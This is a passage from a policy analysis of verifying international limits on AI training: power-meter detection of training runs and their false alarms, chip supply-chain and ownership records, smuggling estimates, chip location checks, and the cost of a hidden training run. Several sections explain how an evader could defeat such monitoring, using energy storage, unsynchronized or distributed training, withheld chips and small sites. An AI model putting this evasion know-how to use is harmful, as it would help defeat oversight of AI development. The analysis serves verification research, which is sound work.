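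Monitoring chips with probes would be a lot of work at a large site. The two probe experiments each monitored one chip, and Kimpson did not test whether one probe could cover several. A site with 100,000 chips might need a very large number of probes, while facility meters only have to cover the site's power connections.

### Work that looks like training

Kimpson and colleagues tested three versions of their facility-level detector on five kinds of computing that do not train a model. These included a non-AI program with a similar cycle, inference requests that arrived at regular intervals, and an oscillation in the equipment that controls a chip's power. Every version flagged all five as training in at least 97% of recordings. One of the five ran every step of training and then discarded the result, so its power pattern was identical to that of real training, and even a better detector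 could not use that pattern to tell them apart.

Seismologists have the same trouble telling chemical explosions from nuclear ones, but they can look for radioactive gas. The equivalent at a data center would be evidence from inside, such as records of what the chips computed. A power alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but it can't prove a violation by itself.

Some false alarms may be easier to avoid than the experiment suggests. Oscillations in power controllers are independent, so across 10,000 chips they should add up to only about 100 times the effect of one, while a synchronized training cycle adds up to 10,000 times. A monitor could also keep a list of a site's recurring signals known not to come from training, as gravitational-wave astronomers do for noise from their own instruments, though compiling it would require access to the equipment. Regular batches of inference are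 probably harder to distinguish from training. A company that uses a model to process a large set of documents overnight may produce a training-like cycle for hours.

Detectors can also miss training runs. Some forms of training don't require the chips to wait for one another, so their activity may not follow a shared rhythm. In one simulation of such training, the three detectors caught between 47% and 100% of runs. Kimpson and colleagues' main results exclude runs with no synchronization at all.

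Energy storage could remove the beat from the power draw of even ordinary training. A battery or similar device between the chips and the meter could level out the load, and honest operators have good reason to install one, because rapid swings of many megawatts can destabilize the grid. According to *EasyRider*, some new data center projects have been refused for this reason. The equipment it proposes would turn sudden drops in load into gradual changes over tens of seconds. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a meter on the chips' side of the storage. But *EasyRider* puts the storage in the racks, so the metering would have to be done there too, losing much of the convenience of a single facility meter.

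The lack of real data makes it hard to judge how serious these problems are. Ko and Zhu based their model of training power on published measurements, and they report that it broadly agrees with public recordings and engineers' experience. They could not check it in detail because companies do not release facility-wide recordings. The 1% false-alarm rate depends on simulated inference, which has weaker support because Kimpson and colleagues built that model themselves and have not compared it with measurements. Seismologists, by contrast, can test a new method on recordings of known explosions and earthquakes.

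### Why the meter needs consent

Unlike a distant seismic station, a power meter works only at a site the monitor already knows about and can enter. Someone has to fit it to the supply cables, make sure no other cable bypasses it, and protect it from tampering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes such sensors among six possible layers of verification and gives satellite images only a supporting role. It also warns that the sensors still have unsolved technical problems.

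In principle, sensors elsewhere on the same grid might pick up the power swings that a training run causes. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion* estimates that a run on 100,000 H100 chips could make the load on the grid swing by 67 MW, and notes that iterations of one to ten seconds match the natural frequencies at which generators in different regions of a large grid can swing against one another. But this research is about keeping the grid stable, and it doesn't establish that anyone could find or identify a data center this way. Grid operators also want to suppress these swings.

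### How much training, and whose

Many proposed rules allow small training runs and restrict large ones, so knowing that a site is training may not be enough. The rhythm doesn't show how much computing a run has done. A site with permission to fine-tune models would also produce a rhythm, and Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their detector could not identify which run it came from or how large that run was.

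Total energy use looks like a natural way to measure the amount, but it works poorly against an operator who is trying to mislead the monitor. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple relation:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

A meter measures only the total power. The energy per operation varies with the format of the numbers, their values and the chip's settings, so a few operations that use a lot of energy can draw as much power as many that use less. Using measurements from A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, the researchers calculated that the work hidden within this uncertainty could, in the worst case, equal 116% of the most the machine could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster format. The worst case assumes that every uncertainty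 favors the operator at once, which may be impossible in practice, but the researchers also found a schedule that hid at least 41% by the same measure.

If that share applied to a site with 10,000 H100 chips, the operator could hide about 3×10^25 operations in 90 days, three times the EU's threshold. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the hidden share to 5.9% by giving the monitor much more access, including the ability to rerun the declared work and compare the energy used. At the same site, the operator could still hide nearly 5×10^24 operations. An energy reading is therefore much more useful for checking a detailed declaration than on its own.

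Finding out whose model is on the chips is a separate problem. Satellite images can't show whose it is, because a new customer can take over the chips without changing anything visible from outside. A power meter doesn't help either, since two customers who train similar models on the same chips may produce nearly the same pattern of power use.

Cloud companies, which rent out computing, know much more. According to Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, these companies already record how many chips each customer reserves and for how long, and they must check customers' identities. They also track energy use and the traffic between machines. They generally don't collect customers' code or data, because doing so would violate privacy. Seferis and Fist argue that these records could help reveal a customer who divides a large run among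 several accounts or companies to stay below a reporting limit.

They assume that fewer than ten companies can host the largest runs and that these companies will report big jobs to one another or to a common regulator. They admit that getting countries to agree on this is the main obstacle. The approach works best when the cloud company and the customer have different interests. A company that trains models on its own chips would be reporting on itself, and a government with a secret project could order its cloud companies not to report it.

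### When training includes inference

Even with full access to the chips, an observer may be unable to classify a job as purely training or purely inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a program. Software or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, although its purpose is to train the model.

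The share of computing spent generating attempts depends on how many of them the developer learns from. Rahman and Tajdari note that working backward through a model takes about twice as much computing as running data forward through it. Generating an attempt needs only the forward calculation, while learning from it needs both, so generating takes about a third as much computing as learning. If the developer learns from every attempt once, generation accounts for about a quarter of the total. If the developer learns from only one attempt in ten, the share rises to 77%. Generation's share of chip time may be higher still, because memory speed limits how fast the chips can generate text.

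The attempts and updates in reinforcement learning also look different to a monitor. The updates should produce the usual training beat when many chips carry them out together, but the attempts are inference and should look like it. A developer can run the attempts on separate chips, or even in a building that never updates a model. A meter at that building might correctly report inference for months while the site did most of the computing for a training run whose updates happened elsewhere. The detection studies don't settle how well their methods would handle this, because none lists reinforcement learning among the ordinary training it recorded or simulated.

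Policymakers can't decide on technical grounds alone whether a computing limit should include the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. Suppose a run used 4×10^25 FLOP in total and kept one attempt in ten for updates. If a rule counted only the computing used for updates, the total would be about 9×10^24 FLOP, just under a limit of 10^25. If the rule counted all the computing, the run would be at four times the limit.

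## Do chip records show where computing power has gone?

An outsider can use public records to work out roughly who bought most of the world's AI computing power. It is much harder to learn where the chips are or who is using them. By the end of 2025, researchers could assign nearly four-fifths of the total to named companies. The rest amounts to several million H100-equivalents. Most of it is probably in ordinary commercial use, but a small part would be enough for a large training run.

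### From a design to a data center

An AI chip begins as a design, which a factory prints onto silicon wafers. Packaging then joins the finished processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which can supply data fast enough to keep it running. A server maker builds the packaged chips into racks, which the owner installs in a data center.

The early steps depend on very few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates their packaging, with no rival of comparable scale. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

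| Step | Who does it | Records that could help a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Mainly Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei | Revenue reports, disclosed shipments |
| Fabrication | Mainly TSMC | Wafers made for each designer |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Memory sales |
| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | Packaging orders |
| Server assembly | Many assemblers and distributors | Invoices, customs declarations |
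| Ownership | Five US companies hold 71% of computing power; many others share the rest | Capital spending, company statements |

A government with access to TSMC's books could probably count new chips quite precisely, but outsiders have to estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* combines company earnings, analysts' figures and press reports, and most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The estimates are most certain for Nvidia, which has disclosed some of its shipments, and least certain for Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) adds estimates of the processors, memory and packaging that the leading designers use. These provide a check on the sales figures, since no designer can ship more chips than its components allow.

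Chips are harder to track after they leave the packaging plant. Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors and records the sale on delivery to them, so its accounts may not show who runs the chips. Chips also take time to install. An Epoch AI researcher estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but were operating only about 16 million, assuming a three-month delay. On that estimate, about 4 million were in transit, on assembly lines or waiting for a data center, and an auditor would have to distinguish them from hidden chips.

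### What the ownership count measures

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's ownership data to estimate how many chips could be hidden. They report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to "other" owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. That last figure is their judgment rather than a count.

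The figures for "chips" are in H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The number of physical chips can be much smaller. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. A missing million H100-equivalents could therefore be as few as 400,000 of these TPUs.

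"Traced" also overstates what Epoch AI did, since nobody followed individual chips to their owners. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data center revenue. It divides that share among the companies using analysts' estimates, then adjusts the result to fit what each company spends on equipment. Sources can differ widely even for a closely watched buyer. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 chips of the H100's generation that year, while the research firm Omdia estimated that it bought 224,000. Meta never confirmed whether it carried out the plan. The difference of 116,000 exceeds the number of H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks trained Grok 4.

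The "other" category is whatever remains after Epoch AI subtracts the chips of the owners it can name, so errors anywhere in the calculation end up there. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted the chips belonging to Oracle, a large cloud company. The mistake had inflated the "other" category by around 1 million H100-equivalents, about the number that Koopmanschap and Barten think might be missing.

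Many of the "other" owners are well known. They include dozens of smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI, the largest of which is CoreWeave. Epoch AI believes CoreWeave probably owned more computing power at the end of 2025 than xAI, which had roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents. If so, CoreWeave accounts for about a fifth of the category. Other owners include national laboratories, businesses that run their own AI systems, and government-supported projects owned mostly by companies.

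The count stops at the end of 2025 and is quickly going out of date. The computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and Broadcom's TPU shipments in one quarter of 2026 equaled about a tenth of all the computing power sold by the end of 2025.

Knowing who owns the chips is not enough to locate them, because a company based in one country may build data centers in another. Epoch AI's ownership data do not include the chips' locations, and even with its separate database of data centers, more than half of the world's AI computing power has no known address. Customs records can help identify the country, though. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses them to estimate that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

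The owner may not be the user either, since large developers often rent their chips. Fortune (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centers there and take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the story. If the report is true, a chip registry could have listed the right owner and building without showing who was training the models.

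### How much a missing million could train

Suppose that someone did gather a million H100-equivalents and ran them together for 90 days, again at 40% of their maximum speed:

1,000,000 chips × 4×10^14 FLOP per second × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3×10^27 FLOP

That is six times the estimated size of Grok 4's training run. It would also take about a gigawatt of server power, roughly a hundred times the level at which satellites can reliably find a data center.

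The unaccounted-for chips are very unlikely to be in one place. They probably belong to many owners, most of whom bought them to serve customers. Bringing them together would mean buying out or coordinating companies that compete with one another. The estimate of 3×10^27 FLOP is therefore an upper bound on what these chips could do in 90 days, and a realistic figure would be far lower.

But the bound applies only to chips without a known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten treat it as an approximate limit on the largest hidden cluster, which assumes that chips with a known owner are not hidden. A government could order a company to supply a secret project from its known stock. For example, a foreign government may know that 1.12 million H100-equivalents are Chinese-owned, but that is little evidence of whether any are being used in a secret training run.

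A diversion of 10,000 H100-equivalents, one percent of the missing million, would also matter. That is enough to pass the EU's training threshold at a site near the limit of what satellites can find. An observer relying on chip records alone would have to account for the world's stock to within 0.05% to rule out a cluster of that size. Epoch AI's sales estimates have a typical error of 50%, which is a thousand times too large.

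Seismic stations can detect a nuclear test without any records of how much plutonium the tester had or where it came from.

### Smuggled chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, so some buyers have a strong reason to hide where their chips are going. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's computing power and a third of China's.

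The estimate combines evidence from both ends of the trade. At the supply end, Epoch AI added up the quantities alleged in indictments and press investigations and got nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90% of the total. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. Prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment that servers worth $510 million reached China, but other passages suggest they believe at least half of the chips did.

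The second case, involving the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, shows how an audit could work. According to the press investigation that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 are mostly a newer model and amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete a training run of more than 3×10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Comparing imports with an inventory can show that chips are missing, but not that they went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. Most of the allegations in Epoch AI's list remain unproven in court.

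Epoch AI then had to guess how much smuggling had gone unnoticed. It assumed that journalists and authorities had found about a quarter of all chip smuggling, and treated anything from 10% to 80% as plausible. It based this assumption on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chip smuggling. This guess is the main reason the supply-side estimate has such a wide range.

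Investigators have also counted sellers inside China. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each and got about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with an estimate of 530,000 from the supply side.

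The two results are reasonably close, and an earlier estimate of 452,000 by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk is in the same range. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. ChinaTalk's estimate started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modeled its sellers partly on CNAS's method, so a mistake in CNAS's work could have carried over into both.

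Customs statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls the pattern "consistent with" smuggling, but countries can also record a shipment's origin or contents differently.

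Tracing individual shipments finds far less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian customs figures. C4ADS also found Chinese government records of universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted chips. It says these findings almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips that the documents mentioned by name.

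Smuggling on this scale left evidence in several places, which is encouraging for a monitor, but much of it came to light long after the chips had moved. Epoch AI points out that detecting a smuggler is easier than intercepting a shipment, because one arrest can expose years of earlier deals. A training run takes only months, so it might be finished before such an arrest.

The smuggled chips may also explain part of the missing million. Their first buyers were often small companies outside China, whose purchases would fall into Epoch AI's "other" category. If all 660,000 were counted there, they would make up about a fifth of it.

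According to Fortune (2025), the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips that enters the country. That could make smuggling harder, but it would not stop Chinese companies from renting chips in Malaysian data centers, which US rules generally allow them to do.

### Chips made in China

Foreign sales records are even less useful for chips that a country makes itself. Huawei designs the best-known Chinese AI chips, the Ascend series. Epoch AI has found no evidence of significant Ascend sales abroad, so it assigns all of the chips to Chinese customers as a group, without estimating which companies own them. Huawei is the only Chinese designer in Epoch AI's sales data, so the count omits chips from smaller Chinese firms.

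By April 2026, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of new computing power in China, at least on paper, after official exports of Nvidia's main chip for the Chinese market stopped. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory.

Huawei's dependence on foreign memory gives outside observers one way to estimate its chip production. Sales by the three big memory makers, plus any smuggling of their products, limit how many chips it can finish. That limit would disappear if Chinese companies made enough memory of their own. Satellite images can partly make up for missing sales records, since Epoch AI found Huawei's large site at Horinger without any sales record of the chips inside.

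### Checking where a chip is

A chip could in principle report its own location. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which servers around the world send the chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a thousandth of a second. If a reply arrives within two thousandths of a second, the chip must be within 300 km of the server, because the message had to go there and back.

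The timing sets only a maximum distance, because a slow network can make a nearby chip seem far away, but nothing can make a distant chip answer too soon. A monitor could confirm that a chip is near a particular server but could not locate it from a late reply. Monitors can use the method without visiting the data center, and it can be set up to disclose only the chip's general area, which may make it more acceptable to owners with secrets to protect.

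The monitor also has to know which chip is replying. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key stored inside it. Anyone who extracted the key could make another device reply in the chip's place, so Scher and Thiergart think the method probably requires more tamper-resistant chips. The method would also work only on new chips with it built in or old chips with a second processor added to run it.

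Inspectors could do the same job without new technology by visiting declared data centers, counting the chips, and installing cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart say this could begin immediately, but the host has to let the inspectors in.

Seven of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations, but practice is well behind. In September 2026, C4ADS was still calling for "meaningful post-sale end-user verification" of the chips that the United States restricts.

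### Tracking chips before searching for buildings

Secret data centers are hard to find, and training could be spread across several of them. Scher and Thiergart give two more reasons to track chips instead. Chips are more directly tied to the activity that an agreement would restrict, since a data center without AI chips cannot train a large model. The chip supply chain is also so narrow that a monitor could start with a handful of factories, whereas almost any large building might be a data center.

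Koopmanschap and Barten propose establishing where every chip is at one moment, then monitoring each one from then on. New chips are easier to account for than existing ones. A monitor would follow them from the factory through packaging to a declared data center, and Koopmanschap and Barten add that countries could stop production at any factory that refused. They consider secret factories for the most advanced chips infeasible today, because such plants are too large and complex. If tracking worked perfectly, a monitor would have to search for hidden sites only once, at the start of an agreement.

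That one search is the weak point of the plan because it has to cover every chip sold before tracking began. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police look for these chips by combining old sales records with mandatory reports, power data, whistleblowers, and inspections of suspicious sites. The Megaspeed case suggests that old import records would help, but also that an inventory may show that tens of thousands of chips are missing without showing where they are.

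If the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, in line with sales, each year of delay in starting to track them multiplies the number a monitor has to find by 2.5. Once tracking starts, the same growth shrinks the older chips' share of the total, to about 16% after two years. But a limit on training is a fixed number of FLOP, and 10,000 untracked chips can do the same amount of computing however many tracked chips are added. AI chips generally last several years, so an evader who kept some back at the start could keep using them long after tracking began.

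## What would an unseen training run cost an evader?

An evader who kept some chips back when tracking began would still have to train a model on them without anyone noticing. Hiding the run would take extra time and money, lower the model's quality and risk exposure, and reducing one of these problems often makes another worse. A smaller site is harder to see, for example, but takes longer to finish the same run, and every extra month gives someone another chance to find it.

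### Ten thousand chips near the satellite limit

A cautious evader might stay near the 10 MW limit that Koopmanschap and Barten give for satellite detection, with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% of their maximum speed, these chips perform 4×10^18 FLOP per second. Dividing the size of a run by that rate gives the time it takes. For a run of 10^26 FLOP:

10^26 FLOP ÷ 4×10^18 FLOP per second = 2.5×10^7 seconds, or about 289 days

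| Training run | Time on 10,000 H100-equivalents | Server power needed to finish in 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | 0.2 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | about a month | 2 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 9.5 months | 21 MW |
| 5×10^26 FLOP | about 4 years | 106 MW |

How much staying small would delay an evader depends heavily on where governments set the limit. The strictest proposals prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, which this cluster would pass in three days and a 1 MW site in a month. The delay is long only if the evader wants a run near the size of the largest open ones. A run the size of Grok 4's would occupy the cluster for four years.

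Using 8-bit numbers could cut these times by up to half. But the calculation assumes that every chip is used for the final run from the first day, and developers also need computing power for experiments to work out how to set up that run. An evader who kept half the chips for experiments would need twice as long.

### How long a run is worth continuing

A four-year run takes patience, but the bigger problem is that a run started later, with better chips and methods, can overtake it before it ends. This is why Epoch AI puts the limit on a run's length at about nine months.

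A simple calculation shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and the computing power it can devote to a new run grows *g*-fold each year. If it starts *T* years before the date, it gets *T* years of computing, but with chips that are weaker by a factor of *g*^*T* than those it could have at the end. The total computing is therefore proportional to *T* ÷ *g*^*T*, which is largest when:

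*T* = 1 ÷ ln(*g*)

Longer runs account for a factor of about 1.4 in the fivefold yearly growth of frontier training compute. More and faster chips account for the remaining factor of about 3.6, which gives a best run length of 9.4 months. This result happens to be close to Epoch AI's estimate, but the calculation leaves out better training methods. If these made each unit of compute four times as useful every year, which is a rough assumption, *g* would be about 14 and the best length would fall to 4.5 months.

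In 4.5 months, the 10,000 H100-equivalents would complete about 5×10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the compute used to train Grok 4. At fivefold growth a year, the largest runs were a tenth of their present size about 17 months ago. The evader would therefore be about 17 months behind a developer who can openly train a model of Grok 4's size in training compute, and further behind the leader if anyone has trained a larger one. The model itself might be less outdated, because the evader could use methods published since then.

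However, the 4.5-month limit applies to a developer who can get more chips by waiting. An evader with a fixed hidden stock of chips gains only better methods by waiting. With the same fourfold improvement in methods, its best run length is 8.7 months, long enough for about 9×10^25 FLOP. An evader may also be able to adopt some new methods without restarting, so none of these limits is firm. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, assumes an evader has at most two years. Over two years, the same cluster would complete 2.5×10^26 FLOP, half the total used to train Grok 4.

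A strict agreement would weaken the argument further. If legal runs stopped growing and researchers published fewer improvements, little would overtake a slow secret run. The economic limit on training time is therefore a poor guide to how long an evader would be willing to wait.

### The hardware bill

A state could easily afford a 10 MW cluster. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), xAI's Colossus had about $7 billion worth of hardware in March 2025 and needed about 300 MW. At the same price per megawatt, 10 MW would cost about $230 million. The price of computing power in Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* works out to about $45,000 per H100, or $450 million for 10,000. The true cost probably depends on the chips and on how much of the building and networking is counted.

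Epoch AI uses the Apollo program as its historical benchmark for spending. At its peak, Apollo used about 0.8% of US economic output, equal to about $244 billion a year today. The more expensive version of the cluster would cost less than 0.2% of that. At the same price per chip, one year of spending on Apollo's scale would buy more than 5 million H100-equivalents, far more than anyone expects a state to hide. A government's main difficulty is getting the chips without leaving a record, and money only partly helps with that.

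Using fewer chips does not by itself make a run more expensive. A developer would need about 21,000 H100-equivalents, costing roughly $950 million, to finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 4.5 months. With 10,000, the run would take more than twice as long, but the hardware would cost less than half as much upfront. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would cost about $7 million before cooling in either case, far less than the hardware.

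Rahman estimates that spreading a 10^25 FLOP run over many small sites would cost the evader about three times as much as a centralized run, with costs rising steeply for larger runs. The estimate extrapolates far beyond any demonstrated distributed run, although Rahman chose mostly pessimistic assumptions for the larger sizes. He does not consider the threefold cost a substantial barrier. That seems right for a state, but a company would have to justify paying three times as much for a model whose origin it could never disclose.

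These figures also exclude the cost of concealment measures such as digging underground rooms, buying through intermediaries or generating power on site. But an evader at an undeclared site would not need the extra computing required to disguise a metered run, because the site would have no meter.

### Staff who keep quiet

A training run needs engineers to build the cluster, technicians to maintain it and researchers who know how to train a model, any of whom could reveal the project. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces, so an evader has another reason to stay small. But an evader who spreads the work over many sites needs more people and leaves more traces, because a single team can no longer maintain all the hardware in one place.

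Several proposals for AI agreements rely on people to expose hidden sites. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five would protect whistleblowers and four include interviews or human intelligence. Only two would monitor where AI researchers work. This could help even without an informant, since specialists who suddenly stop publishing or leave well-known laboratories may be easier to notice than a plain building.

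The risk that someone gives the project away grows with the number of people who know about it and the length of the run. Suppose 100 people know and each has a 0.5% chance per year of giving it away. The chance that at least one does is about 4% in a month, 33% in 9.5 months and 86% in four years. With only 20 people, it is 8% in 9.5 months and 33% in four years. The 0.5% is invented for illustration, and people who work together don't make such decisions independently. Still, the example shows why a slow run can be riskier than a faster one even if the building is equally hard to see.

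The consequences of being caught depend on who the evader is. Rahman notes that California's SB 53, a law that requires developers to be open about training above 10^26 FLOP, sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with a $450 million cluster, such a fine would matter little compared with lost customers or a criminal case. If states had agreed to stop developing advanced AI, one caught breaking the agreement could face much more severe consequences. One reader of a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought that other countries would very likely bomb a secret project once they found it.

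Secrecy also makes the staff less productive. Researchers in a hidden project cannot freely recruit colleagues or ask outsiders for help. They may also have trouble using the best AI systems. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors argued that a secret project would find it very hard to use legally deployed AI for its research, because monitors would be watching what people asked those systems to do. That argument assumes monitoring that governments have not yet built.

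### Chips that fail

Chips wear out, and an evader whose purchases are under scrutiny may be unable to replace them. A reader of the AI Futures scenario called this a serious weakness of secret projects, believing that most AI chips fail within about five years. The reader offered no data, and how serious the weakness is may depend on the exact failure rate.

Chip failures would add little time to a training run of less than a year, but they could prevent a very long one from finishing. If half of the chips failed within five years, at a constant rate, a 9.5-month run on 10,000 chips would take about ten months, and the four-year run would take nearly six years. If nine in ten failed within five years, the shorter run would take about a year, but the longer one would never finish because too few chips would survive to complete it.

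Storing spare chips would leave more chips missing from the records that inspectors check. The old chips would also become less efficient than newer ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that computing per watt improved 1.34-fold a year. After four years at that rate, a rival with new chips could do about three times as much computing on the same power.

### A secret project in the AI Futures scenario

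The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* looks at evasion on a much larger scale. In this scenario, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to control the supply of AI chips, move existing ones to monitored data centers and slow AI development. The project recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, rather than predicting it. The plan has to work even if neither side trusts the other, so the project had to estimate how much a country could still do in secret.

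In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029, or 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million, about half of which are used for AI research and development. The project is small compared with the rest of the world's computing power in 2029, but large by present standards. In 90 days, its chips could complete about 1.6×10^27 FLOP, three times the size of Grok 4's training run.

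AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power by diverting chips without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China runs the effort well and starts a year before the agreement, and that the United States carries out the project's *Plan A* competently. A reader who quoted the estimate in a discussion of *Plan A* put the median at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and one of the authors replied that this was before accounting for detection.

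According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which summarizes the same supplement, the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. If the other 1.5% were all in secret use, they would make up 3 million of the 200 million H100-equivalents, six times as many as in the branch with 500,000. The blog's author helped write the scenario, so his summary is not an independent check.

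An evader would also need buildings and power for the chips. At 1 kW each, 500,000 H100-equivalents would draw 500 MW, as much as fifty sites at the 10 MW satellite limit. More efficient chips would reduce the number of sites, but the project would still be far larger than the 10 MW example. Satellites could find a single site of that size much more easily, while fifty smaller ones would need more staff and more concealed power connections.

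The authors expect such a project to progress slowly towards an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems and progress speeds up sharply. Their best guess is that a tenth of the computing power would make progress towards that point six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. One author said a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power the leading laboratories had before the agreement. If the relationship holds at that scale, progress would be about 14 times slower, with a range of roughly 6 to 22.

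A process that would take an open laboratory one year could therefore take a secret project about 14 years. This fits Astral Codex Ten's summary that a hidden project would need more than a decade. But the result depends heavily on the number of chips. By the same relationship, a project with six times as much computing power would progress about four times as fast, which could cut the time to three or four years.

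The author estimated a chance of around 10% that a secret project would reach "TED-AI" undetected before 2040. TED-AI is AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. He put the chance that the agreement itself would dissolve or become significantly weaker by then at about 50%. These estimates are judgments supported by a model, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that members of its team had different intuitions about covert projects and that considerable uncertainty remains.

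### What readers objected to

Some readers thought the analysis relied too much on counting chips. If researchers discovered a much more efficient way to train AI, a secret project might need far less computing power than an open one does now. One reader estimated that a human brain does about 10^15 operations a second, roughly what one H100 can do. By that estimate, a hidden project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would have over a million times the computing power of a brain but would lack the knowledge of how to use it.

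An author replied that sudden improvements that work with far less than frontier computing power have been rare. He took the long, unsuccessful history of thinking about brain-like designs as evidence that the problem is hard. His argument is reasonable for the odds in any one year, but weaker over the scenario's fourteen years. Estimates of the brain's computing power are also very uncertain, and the comparison with the brain does not show how anyone would find such a design.

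The disagreement depends partly on whether future improvements in methods will need a lot of computing power. One reader estimated that about 90% of improvements do. If so, a secret project could read about most new methods and still gain little from them. The scenario aims to encourage such improvements because they would mainly help legal projects. But its plan also requires laboratories to publish their research, so an evader could also use any method that worked on a small cluster.

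Another reader was less worried about secret projects than the authors were, reasoning that if the United States and China feared AI enough to sign such an agreement, both might want to comply. The reader also thought spies would have a more than 70% chance of discovering a secret project. Others objected that each country could still gain an advantage by cheating, however dangerous it thought AI was, because the agreement would hold its rival back. The 70% estimate is no better supported than the authors' 10%, though both could be right if most projects that spies miss also fail to produce an advanced model.

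### What a nuclear tester pays

Concealment mostly makes a training run slower and more expensive, because an evader can use fewer chips for longer. Two months of training on 5,000 chips can provide as many FLOP as one month on 10,000. A nuclear tester cannot make up for a small explosion this way, since ten one-kiloton explosions do not test a ten-kiloton weapon. In well-monitored regions, a cautious tester who fires in a cavity is limited to less than one kiloton, no matter how long the tester waits.

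Chip failures and other developers' progress still put a practical limit on the size of a hidden run. At 10 MW, that limit is somewhere between 5×10^25 FLOP, for a run of 4.5 months, and 2.5×10^26 FLOP, for a run of two years. It is much less firm than the limit on a hidden nuclear test, because an evader can raise it by accepting a somewhat larger site or a longer wait, whereas a bigger explosion requires digging a bigger cavity.

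A nuclear tester already has its data by the time anyone detects the explosion, but an AI developer could be detected at any point during the training run, and an inspection in the eighth month could stop it. The evader might still keep a usable model, since developers save copies during training, but it would be weaker than planned.

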